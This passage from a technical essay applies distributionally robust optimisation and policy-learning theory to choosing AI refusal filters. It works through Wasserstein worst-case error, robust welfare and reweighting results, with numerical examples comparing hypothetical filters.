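It is easy to check that every t gives a valid upper limit on the error rate. Take any population in the ball and a plan that reaches it at a cost of at most ε. If a request ends up as a mistake, its move must have cost at least its margin, so

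t × cost + max(0, 1 − t × margin) ≥ 1

If a request doesn't end up as a mistake, the left side is still at least zero. Averaging over all requests shows that the share of mistakes is at most εt + E[max(0, 1 − t × margin)].

The difficult part of the theorem is showing that the lowest of these limits equals the worst case. Blanchet and Murthy prove this under weak conditions, mainly that the ground cost is zero only between identical requests and that the set of mistakes includes its boundary, so a request exactly on the threshold counts as a mistake.

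For filter A with ε = 0.005, the greedy method gives 0.04 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.09. The expression in the dual formula is

0.005t + 0.04 + 0.10 × max(0, 1 − 0.1t) + 0.86 × max(0, 1 − t)

Between t = 1 and t = 10, this simplifies to 0.14 − 0.005t, which falls from 0.135 to 0.09. Above t = 10, it is 0.04 + 0.005t, which rises and reaches 0.14 at t = 20. The lowest value is therefore 0.09, at t = 10, as expected.

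In this example the best value of t is 10, which is also the slope of filter A's curve at this radius. Its inverse, 0.1, is a cut-off. The adversary moves every request with a margin below 1/t, none with a margin above it, and as many of those exactly at the cut-off as the radius still allows. All ten vulnerable requests here are at the cut-off, and the adversary moves half of their weight.

Blanchet and Murthy's general theorem also covers other losses. They do not discuss filters, but the extension to unequal losses is short. Suppose a miss has loss M, an over-refusal has loss R, and moving a request cannot change whether it is harmful. The adversary then ranks requests by the loss added per unit of ground cost, which is M/margin for a harmful request that the filter blocks and R/margin for a harmless one that it lets through. With R = 1 and M = 100, the adversary would move a harmful request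 with a margin of 0.5 before a harmless one with a margin of 0.01, because the first adds 200 units of loss per unit of ground cost and the second adds 100.

In their work on linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright keep true labels fixed by setting the transport cost of changing a label to infinity. Every population in their ball therefore has the same prevalence of harmful requests as the reference population. Such a set protects against users who phrase things differently or ask about new subjects, but not against a rise in the number of attackers. To cover that, a company would have to set a finite transport cost for turning a harmless request into a harmful one, or deal with prevalence separately.

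Once a company knows the margins, it can compute the worst case in a spreadsheet. Finding the margins is harder, but Ho-Nguyen and Wright give an exact formula for linear classifiers. When distance is measured in a straight line, the margin of a correctly handled request is the gap between its score and the threshold, divided by the length of the classifier's weight vector. For example, if the weight vector has length 5, a harmless request that scores 2 below the threshold has a margin of 0.4.

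In principle, this formula also works for linear probes on a model's internal activations, such as some of those that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini. The distance would then be between activations, and there may be no real prompt that produces the nearest misclassified activations. If so, the formula understates how far users would have to move and overstates the worst-case error.

A filter built on a large language model has no such formula, so a company would have to search for nearby mistakes, for instance by having another model rewrite prompts. Finding a mistake at a transport cost of 0.3 shows only that the margin is at most 0.3. If the search misses a closer mistake, the estimated margin will be too large and the estimated worst-case error too low.

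### A limit on each request

The sets described so far use the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which limits the average distance moved over the whole population. The adversary can therefore use the entire budget to move a few requests a long way. The distance of order p is the p-th root of the average of the distances raised to the power p, so long moves count for more as p grows. At order infinity, only the longest move counts, and the share of the population that makes it no longer matters, as Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2024 survey.

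In the university example, the plan with a transport cost of 0.12 is better by this standard, because its longest move is 0.8 rather than 0.9. The distance of order infinity is therefore 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if only one coding request in a million turned into a chemistry question.

With a ball of order infinity, the adversary can move each request by at most ε, so it can turn a request into a mistake only if the request's margin is within that limit. The worst-case error is therefore the share of requests with a margin of at most ε. The two orders give quite different results for filter A.

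| Radius ε | Worst-case error, order 1 | Worst-case error, order infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.005 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At the same radius, the worst case under order 1 is at least as bad as under order infinity. If no request moves further than ε, the average move is also at most ε, so the order-1 ball contains every population in the order-infinity ball. This doesn't make order 1 more cautious in practice, because the two orders call for different radii. An average move of 0.5 would be an enormous change in a company's users, while a limit of 0.5 on each request may allow only some rewording.

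Order infinity suits attackers who can each disguise a prompt to a limited extent, and it is closely linked to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. The paraphrased Reddit posts fit it too, because every post moved a little. Order 1 better describes a product that gains a university or a new country as a customer, where most requests stay the same and some are very different.

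### What a small radius favours

The worst case can also guide the choice among many candidates, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright worked out what it favours when the radius is small. Let ρ* be the lowest error rate that any candidate achieves on the sample. Define the margin of a whole filter as the smallest margin among the requests that it handles correctly, and let γ* be the largest such margin among the candidates with error rate ρ*. For small enough ε, the lowest worst-case error that any candidate can achieve is

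ρ* + ε/γ*

and the filter that achieves it is the one with the largest margin among the most accurate. The worst case works as a tie-breaker between equally accurate filters.

This is because a very small budget isn't enough to move even one whole request. The adversary uses all of it on the request closest to becoming a mistake, which raises the error rate by ε divided by that request's margin. One extra mistake on the sample raises a filter's error rate by more than that.

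The order-infinity version distinguishes less between filters. If ε is 0.05, every filter with a 4% error rate and no margin below 0.1 has a worst-case error of 4%, even if its margins are much larger.

The theorem requires ε to be below (ρ̄ − ρ*) × γ*, where ρ̄ is the next error rate above ρ* that is possible on the sample. If filter A is the best candidate, this limit is (0.05 − 0.04) × 0.1 = 0.001, which is the transport cost of moving a single vulnerable request. With a sample of 10,000 requests and the same margin, the limit would be 0.00001. The larger the company's sample, the smaller the changes the theorem covers. By comparison, the university's arrival was a change of 0.11, although on an invented scale. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also note that for most continuous populations the smallest margin is zero, which leaves no margins to compare. I read the theorem as an explanation of why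 the worst case favors larger margins, since the changes it covers are too small to be worth protecting against.

For larger radii, they show that the worst case depends on more than the single closest request. The filter with the lowest worst-case error, ρ, has the largest average margin over the share ρ of requests with the smallest margins. Financial analysts call this kind of average over the worst outcomes the conditional value-at-risk. With ε = 0.07, filter A has a worst-case error of 20%. Its twenty smallest margins are four zeros, ten values of 0.1 and six of 1, which average 0.35, and 0.20 × 0.35 equals the radius of 0.07. As the radius grows, the average includes more of the filter's correct decisions, so a filter with a few more mistakes but larger margins can have a lower worst-case error.

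## How does policy learning guard against a changed population, and what carries over to refusal?

To count a filter's mistakes, someone must be able to tell from each request whether refusing it was right. Policy learning, a field of economics and statistics, instead judges decisions by their consequences. It uses data on past decisions to choose a rule for assigning a treatment based on people's characteristics, such as a rule that offers job training to people with low earnings. Governments and hospitals often apply these rules to people who differ from those in the data, and since about 2020 researchers have developed versions that protect against this.

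### Refusal as a treatment

In policy learning, each person has characteristics X and two potential outcomes. Y₁ is what would happen to that person with the treatment, and Y₀ is what would happen without it. A policy τ sets τ(X) = 1 for people it treats and 0 for everyone else. Its average welfare is

W = E[τ(X) × Y₁ + (1 − τ(X)) × Y₀]

For a refusal policy, the treatment is refusal, and X is everything the system sees of a request, such as its wording and the earlier conversation. Y₁ is then the welfare effect of refusing, and Y₀ is the effect of answering. The policy-learning papers don't apply their framework to refusal, so the implications for filters are derived here, and none of those papers has tested them.

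With the earlier losses of 100 for a miss and 1 for an over-refusal, the outcomes are as follows.

| Request | If refused (Y₁) | If answered (Y₀) | Effect of refusing (Y₁ − Y₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| Harmless | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Average welfare is now the expected loss L with its sign reversed, so maximising welfare is the same as minimising L. But potential outcomes are defined for each person, not each text, so a text can be harmful from one sender and harmless from another.

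### Nature's choice

Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, judge a policy by its robust welfare, the lowest welfare it has in any population within a Wasserstein distance ε of the original one. Their ground cost for changing one person into another is

|change in Y₀| + |change in Y₁| + distance between the two sets of characteristics

Both the requests and the effects of refusing or answering them can therefore shift. The paper proves that the average effect of treatment can rise or fall by up to ε, or by less if the outcomes reach the limits of their range first.

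A company could use this to relate the radius to a rise in attackers. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the average effect of refusing is 0.01 − 0.9999, or about −0.99. If ten in 10,000 are harmful, it is about −0.90. The set therefore needs a radius of at least about 0.09 to include a tenfold rise in attackers. That radius is also enough if the new attackers send the same texts as the harmless users they replace. Each replacement changes the effect of refusing from −1 to 100, a difference of 101, and 0.0009 × 101 is about 0.09.

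Adjaho and Christensen's Proposition 4.1 turns the search over populations into a search over one number, η, much as the dual formula for classification error does:

robust welfare = highest value over η ≥ 1 of { E[min(Y₀ + η × h₀(X), Y₁ + η × h₁(X))] − ηε }

If this value is below the lowest possible outcome, robust welfare equals that outcome instead. For a filter, h₀ is the distance from a request to the nearest one the policy answers, so it is 0 for any answered request. Similarly, h₁ is the distance to the nearest request the policy refuses, so it is 0 for any refused request.

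The "min" is the choice of the adversary, called nature. Nature can put each request on the answered side of the line, where the outcome is Y₀, or on the refused side, where it is Y₁. Moving a request across the line adds a penalty of η per unit of distance. Nature picks the side with the lower total of outcome plus penalty.

A harmful request that the filter refuses has an outcome of 0. Moving it to the answered side changes the outcome to −100 plus a penalty for the move, so the worst-case shift moves it if the distance is less than 100/η. A harmless request that the filter answers is moved only if the distance is less than 1/η. For any η, the worst-case shift will therefore move a refused harmful request up to a hundred times as far as an answered harmless one. Requests that the filter already gets wrong stay where they are.

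The price η can't fall below 1 because nature has another way to spend its budget: it can simply make outcomes worse, losing one unit of welfare for each unit of ε. (If requests couldn't change, this would be nearly all it could do, and it would leave the ranking of policies the same.)

### Two populations with the same average

Adjaho and Christensen illustrate the formula with two invented populations. Each has 12 equally large groups on either side of a diagonal line, with six at distance 1 from the line, four at distance 2 and two at distance 3. Treatment helps everyone on one side and hurts everyone on the other. The best policy is to treat exactly the people who benefit, which gives an average welfare of 1.5 in both populations. Treating everyone gives 0.25, and treating no one gives 0.

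The two populations differ only in whether the people who gain most from treatment are far from the line or close to it. For small ε, the policy's robust welfare falls by 2.5 per unit of ε when they are far from the line and by 5 when they are close. At ε = 0.5, which is twice the average effect of treatment, the policy still has positive robust welfare in the first population and beats both treating everyone and treating no one. In the second population, it does worse than either.

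This suggests that a robust filter should draw the line between refusing and answering among requests where a mistake would do little harm, far from the most consequential decisions. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless cybersecurity requests as a "safety margin", which helps by moving the line away from the attacks.

The example also shows that blanket policies are hard to beat at a large radius. A policy that treats everyone has no cutoff for a shift to move people across, so it loses only ε. At ε = 0.5, its robust welfare is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, compared with −0.5 for treating no one. A company that chose a very large radius would therefore refuse everything or answer everything. That would be absurd for a general product, but perhaps not for a single dangerous subject, such as biology when Anthropic released Fable 5.

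### Identical text from different senders

When harmless users and attackers send the same text, a company that maximises average welfare needs to know only the average effect of refusing it. Robust welfare, which is welfare under the worst-case population shift, also depends on how much the effect varies between senders, because the shift can change the mix of people sending that text.

The "min" in the formula makes nature's result a concave function of the treatment effect. By Jensen's inequality, spreading the effects out around the same average can therefore lower robust welfare but never raise it. Adjaho and Christensen demonstrate this by taking the population in which the large effects are far from the line and adding a random amount, equally likely to be positive or negative, to each person's outcome under treatment. At ε = 0 this makes no difference. At larger radii, robust welfare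 falls as the random amounts grow, and eventually the policy no longer beats treating everyone, or even treating no one.

The effect can be large for filters. Suppose 2% of the people who send a certain text are attackers. That is above the earlier break-even share of about 1%, so refusing is better on average. Suppose also that nobody in the reference population uses a certain rewording at distance 0.5. A budget of ε = 0.01 is enough to move 2% of the senders that far, so if the filter answers the rewording, the worst case is that all the attackers switch to it.

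| Policy | Average welfare | Robust welfare at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the text, answer the rewording | −0.98 | −2.98 |
| Answer both | −2.00 | −2.01 |
| Refuse both | −0.98 | −0.99 |

In the worst case, refusing only the original wording is the worst of the three, because the attackers get through while the harmless users are still refused. Refusing both wordings is the best, but only because no harmless user in this example sends the rewording. If some did, the company would have to weigh the harm of refusing them against the extra protection.

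If all senders were alike and each had the average outcomes, −0.98 if refused and −2 if answered, the same budget would reduce the first policy's welfare only to about −1.00. The average effect of refusing is the same in both cases, so an evaluation that records only each text's average harm would miss almost all of the danger.

### Two outcomes, one record

Robust welfare is hard to compute because a log records what happened after a request was answered or after it was refused, but never both. Even an experiment that refused requests at random would show only how outcomes vary within the refused group and within the answered group. It could not show what would have happened to the same person under the other decision, so it could not show how much the effect of refusing varies from person to person.

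Adjaho and Christensen derive sharp bounds for this case, the narrowest that the two separate distributions allow. Robust welfare is highest if people keep their rank, so that whoever would do best without treatment would also do best with it. It is lowest if the ranks are reversed, because the effects then vary most. To estimate the upper bound, they in effect assume that a treated person at, for example, the 70th percentile would have had the 70th-percentile outcome of similar untreated people if left untreated. For the lower bound, they use the 30th percentile instead.

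They apply the bounds to an experiment on business training for firms run by women in rural Kenya. Of the 2,009 firms in their sample, 1,096 were assigned to training, which raised profits a year later by about 157 Kenyan shillings on average, or roughly 11% of what firms earned beforehand. They compare policies that train firms whose earlier profits fall within a certain range. The policy that does best on average trains every firm with earlier profits between 40 and 3,034 shillings, about 98% of the sample.

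Even this nearly universal policy is fragile. In the optimistic case, where firms keep their rank, a radius of 25 shillings lowers its welfare by more than 100 shillings, compared with only 25 for training every firm. The selective policy still beats training no one up to a radius of about 70 shillings, or 45% of the average effect. In the pessimistic case, it does so only up to about 3 shillings. The experiment can't show which case is closer to the truth.

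The gap is wide because profits vary a great deal both with and without training. The standard deviation of the estimated effects is about 706 shillings if firms keep their rank and 3,225 if the ranks are reversed.

Refusal may be an easier case. In the example with 2% attackers, suppose the company knows the outcomes of refusing and of answering across users, but not which outcomes belong to the same user. The bounds on the first policy's robust welfare are then −2.98 and −2.96. They are close because refusing has a similar, small effect on everyone, so the pairing hardly matters. The true value is the lower one, since the users who would do the most harm with an answer are also those for whom a refusal causes no loss. But this calculation assumes the company knows how often an answer leads to harm, which it rarely knows.

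### Other sets, other changes

Other researchers protect against different changes. In *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a single Kullback–Leibler limit on how far the joint distribution of characteristics and outcomes can shift. One of their examples is an American retailer entering Europe, where the mix of customers differs and similar customers may have different tastes. A robust policy gives up some value if nothing changes, and they compare this loss to an insurance premium.

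Mu, Chandak and colleagues found in *Factored DRO* that a single limit on the combined shift in population and outcomes can fail to protect at all. When outcomes are simply good or bad, it can select the same policy as ordinary averaging. This resembles the earlier result that reweighting doesn't change the choice of filter when every mistake counts equally. They instead set separate limits on the two shifts. For a filter, this would mean first finding the worst plausible effect of answering and of refusing each category of request, and then the worst plausible mix of categories.

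Mu and colleagues also point out that a change in the mix of cases matters only if the policy can't choose the best action for every case. If a filter could make the right decision for each kind of request separately, it wouldn't matter how common each kind was. Real filters fall far short of this, because they apply a single threshold to chemistry students, programmers and attackers.

In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) assumes that the mix of people can change but that treatment has the same effect on people with the same characteristics. In one version, only the shares of known groups can change. A company could apply this version to groups based on language, subject or type of customer. The smallest groups tend to contribute most to one term in Mandal's error bound, so a company would gain most by collecting more data from its rarest users.

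After a launch, the company can see what its new users type but not what they do with the answers. In such cases, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue for correcting directly for the change in characteristics and using worst-case protection only for the outcomes. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, also assumes that the policymaker knows the new population's characteristics, or at least that they are a reweighting of the old ones.

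The two methods measure changes in outcomes differently, which matters for rare disasters. Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so if no answer in the data led to a catastrophe, none will in any population in their set. Kido's set is based on the Wasserstein distance and can include outcomes that don't appear in the data.

In simulations with 19,500 observations, Wang and colleagues report an estimated worst-case reward of 0.168 for their policy and 0.062 for one based on Si and colleagues' method. When they instead drew shifted outcome distributions at random and took the worst result, the two policies scored 0.217 and 0.202. Most of the advantage therefore appears under shifts that random draws rarely produce, and its value to a company depends on how likely the company thinks those shifts are.

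*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) uses Wasserstein sets for both contexts and costs. But its analysis assumes a known, finite list of contexts, each with a positive probability in the original population, so the guarantee doesn't extend to contexts that the original population lacks. To use the method for text, a company would first have to sort requests into categories.

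Translated into the terms of a filter, the sets allow these changes:

| Work | Changes in requests | Changes in outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Reweighting | Reweighting, under the same limit |
| Mu and colleagues | Reweighting | Reweighting, under a separate limit |
| Mandal | Reweighting | None |
| Wang and colleagues | None, after correction | Reweighting |
| Kido | Known, or reweighting | New outcomes possible |
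| Shen and colleagues | Movement between known categories | Movement between known values, under a separate limit |
| Adjaho and Christensen | New requests possible | New outcomes possible, under the same limit |

Adjaho and Christensen's set is the natural starting point for a product entering an unfamiliar market. Its weakness is that it measures changes in requests and outcomes on one scale, so the company must decide how much harm is equivalent to a given change in wording.

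Another approach protects a constraint rather than average welfare. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) studies yes-or-no decisions such as whether to switch on a power plant. Its policies compare a linear score with a threshold, as simple filters do. They minimise cost on the training data but must satisfy each constraint with a chosen probability under every distribution in a Wasserstein set.

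In one small example, a policy earns a reward for choosing "yes" but may do so only when a quantity is at most 1. All ten training values meet this condition, so an ordinary policy learns to choose "yes" every time. It then breaks the rule in four of ten test cases, where the values have drifted above 1. The robust policy starts choosing "no" before the quantity reaches 1, because several training values lie just below the limit. It therefore misses some rewards that it could have earned safely.

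In the larger tests, on power plants and staff schedules, the robust policy was more conservative when the population stayed the same. When the population changed, it cut total costs by up to 76.5% compared with a policy trained to imitate past optimal decisions. The size of such savings depends on how much a failure costs, and in the power-plant test a unit of unmet demand cost 25 times as much as a unit from the most expensive generator.

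The equivalent for a filter would be to minimise over-refusals on the reference population while keeping the miss rate below a limit for every population in the set. This would suit a company that can say how many misses it will tolerate but not how much harm each one causes.

### What a refused request would have led to

A more basic obstacle is that filters usually make the same decision every time they receive the same request. Methods that learn from past decisions generally require overlap, meaning that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each treatment. The Kenyan experiment met this condition by assigning training at random. A filter with a fixed threshold doesn't meet it, because a request that scores above the threshold is never answered. Even a large log therefore contains no information about what would have happened if such requests had been answered. The sharp bounds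 don't help either, because they require the distribution of outcomes under both decisions.

A small amount of overlap satisfies the condition but makes the estimates unreliable. Mandal's method predicts the outcome of each decision, then corrects the prediction using the observed outcome, with more weight on unlikely decisions. If a filter refuses a kind of request 99% of the time, each answered request counts 100 times in the correction, so a few unusual cases can dominate the result.

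Better algorithms can't remove this difficulty. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there are populations in which the policy it learns is expected to fall short of the best policy by an amount at least proportional to 1/√(n × overlap), where n is the number of observations and overlap is the smallest chance of any decision. If the smallest chance falls from 10% to 0.1%, the company needs 100 times as much data to keep this lower limit the same.

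The methods also require that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, reviewers might refuse some requests because of an account's payment history, which the log omits. The answered requests would then come from more trustworthy people than the refused ones, so answering would look safer than it is.

A company could create overlap by answering a small random share of the requests that its filter would refuse. This might be acceptable for mildly inappropriate content, which does little harm, but not for help with chemical weapons, so overlap is hardest to get for the most dangerous requests.

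A shadow deployment is safer, and it shows how the model answers requests that a new filter would refuse but the existing filter allows. For requests that the existing filter refuses, the company can have the model answer in private and ask experts to judge how dangerous the answer is. But experts who see only the text can't tell which senders would have misused the answer. If they assign every sender the same average harm, they ignore the differences between users that lowered robust welfare from −1.00 to −2.98 in the example.

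## When does the worst case choose a different filter from the average?

Computing a worst case takes more work than computing an average, so it is worth doing only if it sometimes leads a company to choose a different filter. For some ambiguity sets, both methods lead to the same choice, however large the radius.

### When only the outcomes change

Adjaho and Christensen study a set in which people's characteristics stay the same but their outcomes can change. For a filter, this means that users send the same requests as before, while answering or refusing them does more or less harm. Proposition 3.1 of their paper gives the robust welfare of any policy:

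robust welfare = W − ε, or the lowest possible outcome if that is higher

where W is the policy's average welfare. With the requests fixed, all the adversary can do is make outcomes worse, at one unit of budget per unit of welfare. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and the one with the highest average welfare also has the highest robust welfare. If outcomes can take any value, the formula is the same for the Wasserstein distance of order 2.

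This is reassuring for a company whose harm labels are rough. Adjaho and Christensen give the example of an experiment that measures test scores when the policymaker cares about educational attainment more broadly. Reviewers' ratings of a filter's mistakes may similarly differ from the harm those mistakes do. If the difference is at most ε on average, the filter with the lowest average rated loss also has the best worst-case guarantee for the actual harm.

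The result also applies to a company that knows how its requests will change, for instance from data on which languages people speak in a new market. The company can reweight its sample to match the new mix and choose the filter with the best average on the reweighted sample. It would choose the same filter if it also guarded against a further change in outcomes.

The filter with the best guarantee may not be the best for the population that arrives. Suppose 0.5% of the people who send a certain text are attackers. With the earlier losses of 100 for a miss and 1 for an over-refusal, answering has an average welfare of −0.5 and refusing has −0.995. If the share of attackers rises to 2%, refusing becomes better. Answering still has the higher robust welfare at every radius, because the adversary can also make refusals more harmful, and each unit of harm it adds uses the same amount of the radius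 whether the filter answers or refuses.

A company may not find that plausible. If it is sure that a refusal never lowers welfare by more than one unit, the welfare of refusing can't fall below −1, while the welfare of answering can keep falling. Refusing then has the better worst case once ε exceeds 0.5, a shift large enough to raise the share of attackers to 1%. Adjaho and Christensen assume the same range of outcomes for both decisions, so their result doesn't cover this case.

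The choice can also change if the company measures each filter by its improvement over answering everything. Adjaho and Christensen extend their result to this measure, which they call welfare gain, but the result needs an exception because answering everything has, by definition, a gain of zero in every population. Once ε exceeds the best filter's average gain, that filter's worst-case gain is negative, and answering everything looks better. Comparing total losses avoids this problem.

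### When the adversary can reweight any request

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves the result mentioned earlier, that reweighting the requests in the sample doesn't change the choice of filter when every mistake counts equally. This holds for any f-divergence, as long as the best filter's worst-case error is below 100%. If the radius is large enough to push that error to 100%, every filter with a higher error rate on the sample also reaches 100%, so the filters tie.

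The key step in the proof is that the adversary needs only two weights, r₁ for every mistake and r₀ for every correct decision. Suppose it gave some mistakes more weight than others. Replacing those weights with their average would leave the total weight on mistakes the same, and it would not increase the divergence, because the function that defines an f-divergence is convex. If e is the filter's error rate, the adversary's problem is therefore to

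maximise e × r₁, subject to: (1 − e) × r₀ + e × r₁ = 1, and (1 − e) × f(r₀) + e × f(r₁) ≤ δ

where δ is the radius. Nothing about the filter appears in this problem except e. Hu and colleagues complete the proof by showing that the solution rises with e.

For the Pearson chi-squared divergence, f(r) = (r − 1)², and the solution is

worst-case error = e + √(δ × e × (1 − e))

until it reaches 100%. Compare filter A from the earlier example, which gets 4 of 100 requests wrong, with a new filter B, which gets 6 wrong. At δ = 0.5, their worst-case errors are 17.9% and 22.8%. A is ahead at any other radius too, until the two tie at 100%.

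Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who tunes a classifier's settings by worst-case error will choose the settings with the lowest ordinary error. A filter's threshold is one of these settings, so a company that counts misses and over-refusals equally would get the same threshold from worst-case error as from ordinary error.

Other measures of bad performance have the same limitation. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studies the average loss over the worst share α of cases. When every mistake counts as 1, this average is e/α, or 1 if e is larger than α. Over the worst 10% of requests, filter A therefore has an error rate of 40% and filter B 60%. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) explains why so many measures agree. If a loss has only two possible values, its average determines its whole distribution. Holland shows that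 the classifier with the fewest mistakes is therefore also optimal by any quantile of the loss, and by measures that give extra weight to large losses.

Zhai and colleagues got around this by choosing a classifier at random for each case. Their example has five classifiers with 90% accuracy, no two of which fail on the same case. Used alone, each classifier is wrong on all of its worst 10% of cases. If the system picks one of the five at random each time, no case has more than a 20% chance of a mistake, so the error over the worst 10% falls to 20% while average accuracy stays at 90%. A random choice of filter might spread over-refusals more evenly among users, but an attacker could resend a blocked request until one of the filters missed it.

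### When whole groups grow or shrink

Hu and colleagues' theorem depends on an adversary that can single out the filter's mistakes. Real shifts in the user population are usually less precise. A new university customer, for example, sends more graduate chemistry questions of every kind, not just the ones the filter wrongly blocks.

Hu and colleagues therefore propose sorting the data into groups and letting the adversary change only the size of each group. The groups could be classes, subcategories, or the times and places at which the data were collected. For the Pearson divergence and a fairly small δ, the worst case is then

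worst-case error = average error + √δ × (standard deviation of the error rate across groups)

Two filters with the same average can now have different worst cases, because one may be much more uneven than the other.

Anthropic's early classifiers, for example, were uneven. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of general chemistry questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. Suppose 5% of chemistry questions are graduate-level, and compare these classifiers with an invented alternative that wrongly blocks 2.5% of general questions and 10% of graduate-level ones. At δ = 0.5, the adversary can raise the graduate-level share from 5% to about 20%.

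| Over-refusal rate on chemistry | Early classifiers | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Worst case, any request reweighted | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| Worst case, only the two groups reweighted | 6.5% | 4.0% |

All the mistakes here are over-refusals and count equally, and both worst cases use the same radius. Restricting the adversary to population shifts that might really happen is enough to change which filter is chosen.

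Hu and colleagues tested this idea by training linear classifiers on eight standard datasets. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of worst-case training, one in which the adversary could reweight any example and one in which it could only change the size of each class. If the classes were harmful and harmless requests, the second kind would protect against a change in how common harmful requests are. The table gives results for three of the datasets, with the worst case taken over changes in class size.

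| Dataset | Training | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| | Any example reweighted | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| | Classes reweighted | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Letter (printed letters) | Ordinary | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| | Any example reweighted | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| | Classes reweighted | 19.3% | 22.5% |
| Satimage (satellite images) | Ordinary | 25.2% | 39.5% |
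| | Any example reweighted | 30.8% | 47.9% |
| | Classes reweighted | 32.2% | 39.6% |

On the census records, reweighting the classes raised the average error by 3.4 percentage points and cut the worst-case error by 11.3. The two errors ended up almost equal, so the classifier must have been about equally accurate on both classes. On the satellite images, the same method raised the average error by 7 points without reducing the worst-case error. A company would need to measure how much reweighting reduces its worst-case error before accepting a higher average error.

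Training with free reweighting had a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight datasets, though sometimes only slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that outliers cause this. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, this kind of training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives more influence to the examples the classifier gets most badly wrong. In a filter's training data, some of those would probably be mislabeled requests.

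### When a miss costs more than a refusal

Few companies would consider a miss and an over-refusal equally bad, and with unequal losses, free reweighting can also change the choice of filter. Suppose a miss has a loss of 20 and an over-refusal has a loss of 1. The first two rows of this table are shares of all requests, not of only the harmful or only the harmless ones.

| | Filter C | Filter D |
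|---|---|---|
| Misses | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Over-refusals | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Average loss | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Average loss over the worst 2% | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Average loss over the worst 1% | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Average loss over the worst 0.1% | 20 | 10.5 |

C has the lower average loss, but D does better on the worst 1% of requests. C's worst 1% contains all of its mistakes, and the remaining 0.8% of requests are correct decisions with no loss, so the average loss over that 1% is 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.10. D makes mistakes on more than 1% of requests. Its worst 1% consists of all of its misses (0.05% of requests) and over-refusals on another 0.95%, so the average loss is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95. The rest of D's over-refusals fall outside the worst 1% and don't affect this average.

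As Holland's explanation shows, the loss can now be 0, 1 or 20, so two filters with similar average losses can differ in how much of that loss comes from rare mistakes with a loss of 20.

Under Zhai and colleagues' definition, averaging over the worst 1% is the same as letting an adversary multiply the weight of any request by up to 100. Filter D is better when the average covers between the worst 0.05% and the worst 1.15%, and filter C is better when it covers more. The adversary must therefore be able to multiply weights by about 87 before D becomes the better choice, which sounds like an implausibly large shift.

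A much smaller shift is enough to change the choice if it affects only harmful requests. If they became 40% more common and the error rates stayed the same, C and D would have about the same average loss, and any further rise would favour D. The average over the worst requests doesn't reflect this kind of shift because it multiplies misses and over-refusals by the same factor, as long as all of the mistakes fit into the worst share. The Pearson set gives more of the extra weight to mistakes with higher losses, so the choice changes at a radius of only about 0.00055, when the adversary has roughly doubled the weight of the misses.

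A company mainly worried about more attackers would do better to vary the prevalence of harmful requests directly, or to treat harmful and harmless requests as two groups, than to target the worst 1% of requests. That target corresponds to a change in users that nobody expects.

### When requests can turn into different ones

With a Wasserstein set, the worst case can choose a different filter even if every mistake counts equally and there are no groups. Filter A has 10 correct decisions with a margin of 0.1 and 86 with a margin of 1, which gave a worst-case error of 0.04 + 10ε up to ε = 0.01 and 0.13 + ε after that. Suppose filter B's 94 correct decisions all have a margin of 0.5. Turning one of them into a mistake costs 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so B's worst-case error is

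0.06 + 2ε

until it reaches 100% at ε = 0.47.

| Radius ε | Filter A | Filter B | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% | A |
| 0.0025 | 6.5% | 6.5% | Tie |
| 0.01 | 14% | 8% | B |
| 0.05 | 18% | 16% | B |
| 0.07 | 20% | 20% | Tie |
| 0.2 | 33% | 46% | A |
| 0.47 | 60% | 100% | A |

The choice reverses twice as the shift in users grows. With almost no shift, A is better because it makes fewer mistakes. It soon falls behind because the adversary needs only a small shift to turn its ten vulnerable requests into mistakes. A's remaining requests all have a margin of 1, and each takes twice as much shift to turn into a mistake as one of B's, so A eventually becomes better again. Beyond ε = 0.87, both filters get everything wrong. With more varied margins, the better filter could change many times.

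A company that wants a robust filter also has to decide how much change in its user population the filter should withstand. If it sets this radius too large, it can end up choosing the same filter it would have chosen with no protection against change.

A limit on the error rate can make this decision easier. If the company can accept an error rate of up to 10%, B is better, because the population must move by 0.02 before B exceeds that limit but by only 0.006 before A does. A is better if the limit is below 6.5% or above 20%. The switch at 20% probably matters less in practice than the one at 6.5%, since few companies would accept a filter that gets a fifth of all requests wrong.

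If we limit how far each request can move, instead of how far requests move on average, the better filter also changes twice, but at different radii. A is then better up to a radius of 0.1, B from 0.1 to 0.5, and A again from 0.5 to 1.

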